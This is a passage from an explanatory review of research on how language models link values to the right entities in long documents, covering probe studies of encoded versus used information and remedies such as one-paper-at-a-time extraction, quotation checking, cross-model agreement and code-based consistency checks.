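Llama's near-perfect result in the third situation shows that a larger model can undo a removal, but Llama was still less accurate after many changes to the same box. With two worked examples in the prompt, it named a box's exact contents 91% of the time after one change to that box and 57% of the time after seven.

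### Documents that revise earlier values

Suppose a report lists 120 patients in drug A's trial on page 2 and corrects this to 118 on page 30. If a model works as Tang and colleagues describe, it keeps both numbers linked to the same trial and attribute, and has to choose between them when someone asks. The lexical mechanism can't separate them because the words "drug A" and "patients" match both passages. Order can separate them, but it is least reliable in the middle of a list. *Learning to Forget* (2026) makes the related point that attention includes every earlier entry at each step and has no separate way to exclude outdated ones.

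This fits the tests by Wang and Sun, in which models returned older values even though the prompt named the keys in advance. When there were many updates, those values often came from the start of the stream, which is also where Zhou found the most accessible address. Nobody has tested whether the two findings have the same cause.

A correction might also affect the wrong trial. If a report withdraws the figure of 120 patients for drug A's trial, and drug B's trial really did have 120, a tag on the number itself could make the model less likely to give 120 for drug B. This would be the pill error with numbers instead of objects. But Tang and colleagues tested only explicit instructions to remove objects, and real corrections usually give a new value without telling the reader to discard the old one.

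The leading models that Petty and colleagues tested on StateBench in September 2026 handled overwritten values well. These models may track values better as they read, or they may just be better at finding the latest value at the end. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that recent frontier models may bind in more sophisticated ways, but they infer this from the models' correct answers rather than from an analysis of activations.

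## Can a model hold the right link and still give the wrong answer?

A model can hold the right link and still give the wrong answer, at least if it is a small open model. In several experiments, a probe could read the right value from a model's activations on the same trials where the model gave a wrong one. It is harder to show that the model could have used what the probe found, and outsiders can't run such tests on closed models.

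### Not answering, and answering wrongly

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models artificial texts with two links. A text sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler, KEY2 to "banana". More filler follows, then a question about the value of KEY1 and the start of the answer, so the next token should be "apple". The distance *k* is the number of filler tokens between a link and the question. In a second version, a single key gets three values in turn and the question is about the first.

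A model can fail to give the right value in two ways, and only the second is a binding error. It may not start to answer, and produce a comma or a remark instead of one of the roughly 50 words that could be a value. Or it may choose the wrong one of those words, such as "banana".

Karim and colleagues conclude that binding errors dominate when the task is hard, but this depends on the filler. In their main tests, the filler repeated the competitor 12 times. An appendix also gives results for filler that just repeats one token. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, had these results on the task with two keys:

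| Distance *k* | Correct, competitor repeated | Binding errors, as a share of errors | Correct, plain filler | Binding errors, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.9% | 100% (one error) | 3.0% | 43% |
| 256 | 10.7% | 65% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 512 | 0.3% | 98% | 0% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 0% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

With plain filler, the model failed just as badly at long distances, but almost always because it never started to answer. Binding errors therefore dominated largely because the competitor was repeated. We can also learn little about ordinary text from these scores, since 256 tokens is less than a page. Gemma 2 2B, a model of similar size, got 99.5% right at that distance.

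### The probe and the restated link

The researchers then trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's final-layer activations at the point where the answer should appear. They used half of 800 trials for training and tested the probe on the binding errors in the other half. At *k* = 256 on the two-key task, the probe identified the right value in 74% of these errors, compared with about 2% for guessing. A probe of the middle layer identified it in 8%, so the right value became readable late in the model's processing.

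The 74% is the highest of four results. At *k* = 512, the probe was right in 39% of binding errors. When the question asked for the first of three values, the probe was right in 35% at the shorter distance and 12% at the longer one.

Karim and colleagues also tested a repair that restated the correct link every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. At *k* = 1,024, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400, and its accuracy on the three-value task from 0 to 76%. Llama 3.2 3B gained nothing on the three-value task at *k* = 2,048, because it no longer started to answer.

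The repair shows that distance was the obstacle, but it isn't evidence that the model still held the original link. A restatement every 128 tokens puts a fresh copy close to the question, and the table shows that the model rarely failed at that distance. The researchers report no probe results for *k* = 1,024, so the value may no longer have been readable there. They designed controls with irrelevant and false restatements, which would show whether the repeated format alone helps, but they report no results for them.

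### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues define *available information* as what the activation reveals about the right value, and *used information* as what the model's answer reveals about it:

$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(V; H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V; Y)$$

Here *V* is the right value, *H* is the activation, and *Y* is the candidate the model prefers. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

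Suppose drug A's sample size is equally likely to be 120 or 210, and the activation always differs between the two cases. One bit of information about the sample size is then available. If the model answers 210 every time, it uses zero bits, because its answer is the same whichever value is right. Used information can't exceed available information, because the model computes its answer from the activation.

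Under this definition, used information is different from accuracy. A model that always swapped the two numbers, and so always gave the wrong one, would score a full bit, because anyone who knew about the swap could work out the right number from the answer.

The researchers estimate used information from the error rate ε among *M* equally likely candidates:

$$I_{\text{used}} \ge \ln M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

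*h*(ε) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. In the probe experiment at *k* = 256, the model preferred a wrong candidate 74.5% of the time. With 50 candidates, this means by the formula that the model used at least 0.45 of the 3.9 units of information needed to identify the value. The same formula gives 2.3 units for the probe's 74% accuracy.

These two figures suggest a large gap but don't prove it. The 0.45 is a minimum, so the true amount could be higher. The researchers note that the 2.3 is only a rough guide, because it comes from the errors alone.

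### What a successful probe proves

A probe might also produce the right answer when the model doesn't encode it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for sums, where a probe that can read the two numbers might learn to add them itself. In a binding task, a probe could read which values appear in the text and guess one of them.

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested for this by keeping a list of eight links fixed and changing only which entity the question named. The probe's answer changed to match the entity named, with an average accuracy 37 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the listed values. The probe was therefore reading something specific to the link being asked about. When the models answered incorrectly, however, the probe recovered the right answer only 32% of the time on average.

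When a model answers wrongly even though its activation contains the right answer, it may not have discarded that answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Applied to the drug report, suppose a model always gives 120 a score of 0, and gives 210 a score of −1 when 210 is right and −2 when 120 is right. The model always answers 120 because 120 always scores higher. A probe can find the right answer on every error, but so can anyone who sees the two scores, since the score for 210 shows which number is right. The information is still present in the scores, and the model goes wrong only because it picks the highest one.

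To test whether Pythia 1.4B, an older open model, loses information between its final activation and its scores for the candidates, researchers trained a classifier on each. On the model's errors, the activation classifier was right 14% of the time and the score classifier 18%, and a more sensitive measure showed no clear difference between them. These results give no sign that the activation held information the scores lacked.

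Both figures are close to the 17% expected from guessing among the six values in the text. In the earlier study, a probe was right on 64% of the same model's errors. That probe read the layer that worked best on separate trials, and its training and test prompts had the same wording, whereas the later classifiers were tested on new wording. A probe's accuracy evidently depends on which layer it reads and how similar the test prompts are to its training prompts.

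Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Whenever the probe disagreed with the model's answer, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the activation towards the value the probe had read, without using the answer key. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, and from 32% to 75% in Pythia 1.4B. Random pushes of the same size corrected only 2 to 18% of the errors. The method also made up to 36% of correct answers wrong.

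These repairs show that the information a probe decodes can be used to steer the answer. They don't show that the unaltered model could use that information on its own, because the researchers took the value from the probe and pushed the model towards it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in vision models that count objects, where patching some activations changed the answer even though probes could decode little from them.

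### Why a readable value can lose

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of models that answer with an outdated value. In one of their dialogues, a person first prefers to learn visually and later switches to reading. When the models gave an old preference, a probe trained on their activations still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels, that probability was only 3 to 6%, so the probe's success depended on a real pattern in the activations.

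When Qwen answered wrongly, old values received a larger share of its combined attention to old and current values. The share was 19 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly, after adjusting for length. Redirecting attention to the current value changed the answers in several models, so this shift toward old values was probably a cause of the errors.

Several old values can together get more attention than the current value, even if each one is a poor match. Suppose the current value has an attention score of 3 and ten old values each score 1.5. The current value gets more attention than any single old one, but only 31% of the total. In the simplified model that Guo and colleagues analyse, the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention, so the answer would be outdated 69% of the time.

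### Slots for the current and the previous entity

A model can also answer correctly without using some of the information it holds. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Four sentences per character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or courage. The researchers recorded activations from layer 45 of 64 at the full stops.

An ordinary probe looks for each trait in one direction, wherever it appears. But an activation in Bob's description might contain Alice's trait as well as Bob's, each in a different form. The *multi-slot probe* therefore has several classifiers, or slots, each with its own directions for the 15 traits. A router for each character learns which slots to read at which token. For character *e* at token *t*, the predicted probabilities are

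$$p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_k \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\right)$$

where *z* is slot *k*'s scores for the traits and α is the weight the router gives that slot. The softmax turns the total scores into probabilities, as in attention.

The researchers didn't specify what each slot of the probe should contain. With one slot, the probe identified 30% of the traits across all characters and positions, compared with about 7% for guessing. Two slots raised this to 47%, and four to 56%. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before. The directions of these two slots were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The traits of earlier characters were much harder to identify, except for those of the first character in the list.

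To find out what the model uses these slots for, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They patched in activations from a list in which Alice had a different trait or place. Bob's sentence was the same in both lists, so its activations differed only in the information they contained about the other characters.

| Question | Does changing the information about Alice on Bob's tokens affect the answer? |
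|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | No |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

The experiment on the question about opposite traits added a direction to the activations instead of patching them. Patching Alice's own tokens did change the answers to the two factual questions. The model apparently searches for "tall" in the form it has on the tall character's own tokens, and the copy on Bob's tokens has a different form.

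The experiments don't show why training produced this arrangement, but the arrangement may prevent binding errors. If a search for "tall" also matched Bob's tokens, the model might answer that Bob is tall. Leaving the copy unused does no harm here because the original is still on Alice's tokens.

### Two links on one word

This arrangement could cause problems when one word has to carry two links, as in Bogdan and Lindsey's test sentences: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Because attention can't draw on later words, the model has to record both links at "food" or later.

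The model has to record more than which words came before. "Alice", "Bob", "prepares" and "consumes" all come before "food", and all four appear again before "drinks". The model has to record at "food" that Alice goes with "prepares" and Bob with "consumes", and the reverse at "drinks". The same problem could arise in a medical report that says "Drug A raised, and drug B lowered, blood pressure."

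There are four questions, one for each person and verb. Suppose a model records only the nearer pair for each object, so it links Bob to consuming food and Alice to consuming drinks. It gets both questions about consuming right. If it guesses between food and drinks on the two questions about preparing, it gets half of those right on average, for an expected score of 75%. A score of 75% or lower is therefore no evidence that a model can attach two links to one word.

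Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-R1 also gave many wrong answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts, and they also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". The errors evidently came from the wording rather than the number of facts.

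Bogdan and Lindsey didn't check whether the activations contained the missing links, so these wrong answers may have come from models that never stored them. The researchers also began each answer for the model, so it couldn't reason first. A model that reasons in writing could split the sentence into four short ones and avoid the difficulty.

Researchers don't know how the newer models succeed. The models might combine each person and verb into one vector, keep the two pairs in separate slots on the same word, or put one pair on "food" and the other on the full stop after it.

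### Real documents and closed models

The results are clearest for one-word answers in artificial texts and weaken when the text is more natural. Karim and colleagues also ran a version based on notes, with the answer choices in random order. Llama 3.1 8B got 43.5% right with no filler and 43% with 2,048 tokens of filler, so distance had little overall effect. Restating the link at the longest distance raised its accuracy only to 60%. Gemma 2 9B improved from 33% to 82% as the filler grew, and reached 100% with the restatement.

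A model might not carry a link forward through a long document. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave models two entities with different colours and found that a probe's slight ability to tell which entity had which colour disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that models reread a link from its source when a question needs it. If so, a probe at the end of a 40-page report would find the right odds ratio only if the model had already begun to retrieve it. Finding nothing there would not show that the model had failed to record the link on the page where it appears.

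*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved documents, a setting closer to practical use. In 16 models, a simple probe could reliably detect whether the documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory, yet the models answered confidently even from contradictory ones. This is a similar gap between the information a model encodes and the information it uses, but it concerns the evidence as a whole rather than one link.

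Outsiders can study closed models only through their answers. Guo and colleagues gave two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 places. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, but nine of its responses were cut off at the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final arrangement. They could therefore read a link that was written down, but they had to work out the links in the long logs and may never have had the right ones.

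Another method is to ask the model for the supporting line numbers along with its answer, as in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026). A model that cites the right line but gives the wrong value has found the evidence but failed to use it properly. This method works with any closed model, but it can't show whether the model's activations contained the right value.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that only a small part of what the model encodes is available for it to report and reason with flexibly. The distinction between encoded and used information seems to apply to a large commercial model too. But the finding concerns concepts the model could put into words, and it doesn't show how often Claude has the right link when it gives a wrong one.

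## What reduces wrong links?

Giving a model one document at a time has the strongest evidence of any remedy. It raised the average score for linked findings by ten points in the November study by Tan and colleagues. It also stops the model from taking a value from another document, but it can't prevent a swap within a document. Researchers have tested most other remedies only for overall accuracy, so it is often unclear whether they reduce wrong links or just omissions and formatting mistakes.

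### One document at a time

Tan and colleagues ran every query both with all of a field's papers in the prompt (*global input*) and with one paper per call (*per-paper input*), after which a last call to the same model merged the results. These are the average scores of the five models:

| What the query asks for | Global input | Per-paper input |
|---|---|---|
| Single study descriptors | 69.6% | 63.0% |
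| Linked study descriptors | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| Single fields of findings | 63.5% | 65.8% |
| Linked findings | 38.1% | 48.3% |
| Exact statistics on descriptors | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| Exact statistics on findings | 2.2% | 2.7% |

All five models did better on linked findings when given one paper at a time than when given all the papers together. The gain ranged from 5.5 points for Gemma 4 to 22.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, though some of Qwen3.5-9B's gain may have little to do with links. When the query asked for each variable with its unit, it scored 51.6% with one paper at a time and zero with all the papers together, which suggests that it gave no usable answer in the second case.

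The gains also differed between queries:

| Model | Pairs, global | Pairs, per-paper | Six-part record, global | Six-part record, per-paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 40.0% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.3% | 58.9% | 40.7% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 44.1% | 24.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.8% | 31.0% | 5.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.2% | 44.0% | 7.7% | 18.1% |

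GPT-5.4's score for the six-part record nearly doubled, but its score for pairs of predictor and outcome hardly changed. Pair scores also hardly changed for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-122B, so the other papers in the prompt can't have been what made pairs difficult for these three models. Qwen3.5-122B lost 20 points on the six-part record for no clear reason, so it is worth testing a particular model before relying on this method.

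The gains on the six-part record have two possible explanations. The model no longer sees effect sizes from other papers that it could confuse with the right one. The answers are also much shorter, since a single paper has about 23 effect sizes on average and a field has 153 to 328, so the model has fewer chances to leave something out. Keeping all the papers in the prompt but asking about one at a time could separate the two explanations.

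Tan and colleagues describe a shift from missed items to surplus ones when a model reads each paper separately. Only Gemma 4 lost precision, which fell from 69.7% to 65.6% on its merged lists of findings while recall rose from 49.6% to 71.2%. For the other four models, precision on these lists rose by 8 to 17 points, so their omissions mostly fell faster than their surplus items.

Most of the drop for single descriptors comes from MiniMax-M2.5's score for the sample size, which fell from 78.9% to 18.4% and accounts for four of the 6.6 points lost on average. The drop in exact statistics comes from one question, which asks how many different countries the papers cover. Models answered it correctly in 68% of cases with global input and 16% with per-paper input, possibly because separate calls wrote the same country in different ways and the last call counted it twice.

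A full run takes 1,482 calls with per-paper input and 130 with global input, but the per-paper calls are much shorter, and the total running time was about the same.

### Smaller pieces and teams of agents

Some systems split documents into much smaller pieces. In *Recall Them All*, Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to extract long lists from novels, such as all of Harry Potter's friends. Their method, L3X, searches the books for promising passages, gives the model a few at a time, and then prunes the combined list of answers. A passage may not name the people it is about, so L3X adds the names of people and places from the ten passages before it.

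Searching for passages raised recall from about 48% to 84%, but only 14% of the names listed were right. Many of the wrong names presumably belonged to real characters who were not the person's friends, which would make them binding errors in the broad sense. Asking the model to confirm each name was meant to remove these errors, but the model rejected too many correct names. With at least half of the list right, this method recovered 32% of the true names, while a simpler rule that favoured names the model had listed often and with high confidence recovered 49%.

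Splitting the work also creates a risk that the results will be joined incorrectly. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) uses two passes to extract data from a printed 1921 directory of physicians. In one pass, a model reads the text of a page and lists the physicians under each town. In the other, it reads the page image and extracts each physician's details. A program then matches the two sets of results by physician name, allowing for small spelling differences. If a physician has no town listed, the program uses the one carried over from the previous page.

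Each pass alone matched 92 to 93% of the rows that people had transcribed, with a precision of about 95 to 96%. The full method found slightly more physicians, matching 94.1% of the rows, but a slightly larger share of the rows it produced were wrong, giving a precision of 94.1%. The joining rules could also cause binding errors, for example if two physicians with similar names lived in different towns.

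An *agent* is a model that plans its own steps and uses tools, and it can give parts of a document to other agents. Tan and colleagues left agents out of their study and treat per-paper input as the basic form of what agents do, which is to split the work and then merge the results. Agents can also go back to a page when two results conflict, which might catch errors that a fixed split would miss. No published test seems to compare a team of agents with a single model on the same records and count the wrong links.

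### Asking for the source passage

Many systems ask the model to quote a passage in support of each value or claim. A program can then search the document for the quotation, which makes invented values easier to detect. In *EVis+* (2026), a system that helps geoscientists explore data using published papers, a program checked 1,338 quotations this way. It found matches for 92.7% of them, though only 24.1% were exact copies and 26.8% were paraphrases. Of the 1,240 matched quotations, 57 (4.6%) were attributed to the wrong publication. Two of the eight collections of papers accounted for 39 of these errors, so the rate depends heavily on the material.

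*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) presents a way to keep quotations from being attached to the wrong document. The model must name a document before each quotation, and a program then allows only tokens that continue a passage from that document. The quotation is therefore always genuine, but the model can still name the wrong document or support a claim about drug A with a sentence about drug B.

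Errors of this last kind occurred in a test of TrialMind, a GPT-4-based system that extracts data from clinical studies and links each value to its source. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, sorted 76 errors it made when extracting results. Only three were invented values, while 36 were inaccurate extractions. The inaccurate extractions often came from papers that gave one number for all patients and another for a subgroup, such as patients with a particular lung cancer. A reader who follows the link will find the number in the paper, and will catch the error only by noticing that it belongs to the wrong group.

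The links seemed to make checking faster. Two people each extracted data from five studies by hand and from five others by correcting TrialMind's output. Correcting the output took 63.4% less time and gave 23.5% higher accuracy. The test was very small, but it suggests that source passages are most useful when a person reads them.

### Checking each link

A program can also check extracted numbers, but it has to do more than find them in the source. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numbers from papers in which AI agents reported the results of their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

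Their own checker also compares the words around the number. If *C* is the set of words near the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words attached to the same number in a results file, such as its row and column names, the match scores

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The checker certifies a number only if this score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten decoys. Each decoy is the same sentence with the number replaced by a nearby value, such as 0.4573 or 0.4593 instead of 0.4583. If a decoy scores just as high, the match could be a coincidence.

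Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) came from the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct. A failed check is therefore a reason to recheck a number, not evidence that it is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised more of the correct numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

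The checker could still miss a swap between two entities with similar labels. Suppose a summary gives drug A an odds ratio of 0.80, and the results file lists 0.80 under "drug B odds ratio". Three of the four words match, so the score is 3/(√5 × √4), or 0.67, far above the threshold. Drug A's correct odds ratio, 1.40, is too far from 0.80 to be one of the decoys. A better test for binding errors would use the other entities' values as decoys.

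Tests of language models as checkers have had very different results. *ScientistCrew* (2026) changed citations in a paper so that they pointed to the wrong source, and a model found every changed citation in all three repetitions without flagging any of the unchanged ones. In the older test by Stewart-Evans and colleagues, a model found none of the 40 cells affected by swapped rows and columns. The two tests used different models and instructions, and also different kinds of error. A model can tell from the content that a paper on one method doesn't support a claim about another, but a swapped number can be as plausible as the correct one, such as a sample size of 210 instead of 120.

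A general instruction to review the output may achieve little. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, had GPT-5.2 extract observations from conversations between nurses and patients. A second call received the conversation and the first output, and was instructed to remove unsupported items and add missing ones. This raised F1 from 80.27% to 80.36%. But the conversations averaged only 192 words, so they are a poor test of binding in long documents.

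### Agreement between models

Another way to find errors is to give the same document to several models and check only the answers that differ. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models for 22 facts about each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. All four models gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items, and 95.3% of these answers were right, ignoring differences in wording. The individual models were right on 80.5 to 83.4% of all items.

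The models often went wrong together. All four gave the same wrong answer on 43 of the 1,994 items. If each model were wrong 18% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be wrong on only about two. Agreement was also less useful for more complex fields. When the wording had to match, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time for the simplest fields but only 38.1% for the most complex, though that second figure rests on only 21 unanimous answers.

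Sanlier and colleagues estimate that accepting unanimous answers and quickly checking those on which three models agree would cut review work by about 59%. This assumes a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full one.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) used two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to extract data from eight studies of knee surgery. Both models were fully correct in 315 of 384 fields (82%) and both were wrong in 15 (3.9%). If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only one or two fields. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in its table add up to 88.3%. The whole extraction cost $3.22, so a second model is cheap compared with a second human reader.

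Both studies scored single fields, so they don't show how often models agree on a record with a wrong link. Checking for agreement should catch an error that only one model makes, but it won't catch one that the document leads both models to make. For example, if two models assign predictor and outcome by order of mention, as Tan and D'Souza observed, they will agree on the same reversed record.

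### Step-by-step reasoning and self-review

In Oami and colleagues' test on sepsis trials, asking the models to review and improve their answers barely changed the number of incorrect outcome values. Telling them to think step by step had just as little effect. In the first session, GPT-4o made as many of these errors as with the standard prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet made one more, and Gemini 1.5 Pro made two fewer.

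Self-review did produce one large improvement, raising Gemini's share of error-free outcome values from 27.8% to 63.0%, mainly because Gemini left out far fewer values. In the first session, its missing values fell from 136 to 73, while GPT-4o's rose from 62 to 77 and Claude's from 26 to 41. Self-review also raised the average time per article from 19–46 seconds to 53–107 seconds.

These models date from 2024, and many newer ones reason at length before they answer. Reasoning could help with binding, because a model can write out which group a number belongs to before it fills in the record. But the model could also repeat its first misreading. No published extraction test seems to have counted wrong links for the same recent model with and without reasoning.

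### Fixed formats and code

Giving the model a schema is a good way to prevent structural errors. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, fewer than 3% of outputs had syntax errors. A program sent each failed output back to the model until the structure was correct. Free-text fields were much harder to check, because checking them would require another model, which could also make mistakes.

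Output that fits the schema can still contain wrong values. After Karim and Uzuner checked GPT-5.2's output against the schema, 110 of its 2,844 items still had the wrong value in a field that applied to the patient. In 159 other cases, an item counted as wrong only because of how the field's number was written, such as "3" instead of "03".

Stricter rules can catch some wrong links. *VERITYGATE* (2026) separately checks whether the cited evidence exists, whether the numbers match it, and whether it is the right type for the claim. For example, a claim that a fee is worth paying must cite the calculation of when the fee pays for itself. This last check catches a value linked to the wrong attribute, but not a swap between drugs A and B, because both odds ratios are the right type of evidence.

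Ordinary code counts and averages more reliably than a language model. Models so often turned fairly good lists into wrong statistics that Tan and colleagues recommend leaving this last step to a program. Code would remove arithmetic mistakes, but a mean calculated from the wrong sample sizes would still be wrong. For findings, the lists contained so many errors that better arithmetic would rarely be enough.

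TrialMind has the model write a short Python program to convert trial results into a standard form. TrialMind got 65 to 84% of the results right, depending on the type of treatment, compared with 50 to 54% for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. People did the calculations for GPT-4, so the code can't explain the difference, which must come mainly from finding the right numbers.

Code can also check whether numbers are consistent with each other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the test statistics reported with them. It found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it checked. A similar program could catch a swapped odds ratio if the record also included how many patients recovered in each group. For drug A, the recalculated ratio would be 1.4, not the recorded 0.8. The program would miss the error if the model had taken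 all the numbers from drug B's trial, because they would still be consistent.

### Training and clearer documents

Training on texts with many competitors might reduce wrong links, but the evidence is indirect. Li and Webb found that small networks developed binding IDs only when their training data was suitably varied, and Petty and colleagues found that some models failed on lists longer than those in their training. Scores on MRCR, which is full of near-identical competitors, rose steeply during 2026, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from training on similar tasks. Nobody seems to have trained a model on such texts and then counted wrong links in records from real documents.

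It may be easier to change the document than the model. Restating a link close to the question restored a small model's accuracy in the test by Karim and colleagues, and scale errors almost disappeared when company filings labelled every figure. A program could similarly rewrite each table cell in a research paper as a full statement, with the drug, patient group and unit next to the number. This would put each value closer to its labels, but the program would first have to read the table correctly, and any wrong link it made would look like part of the source.
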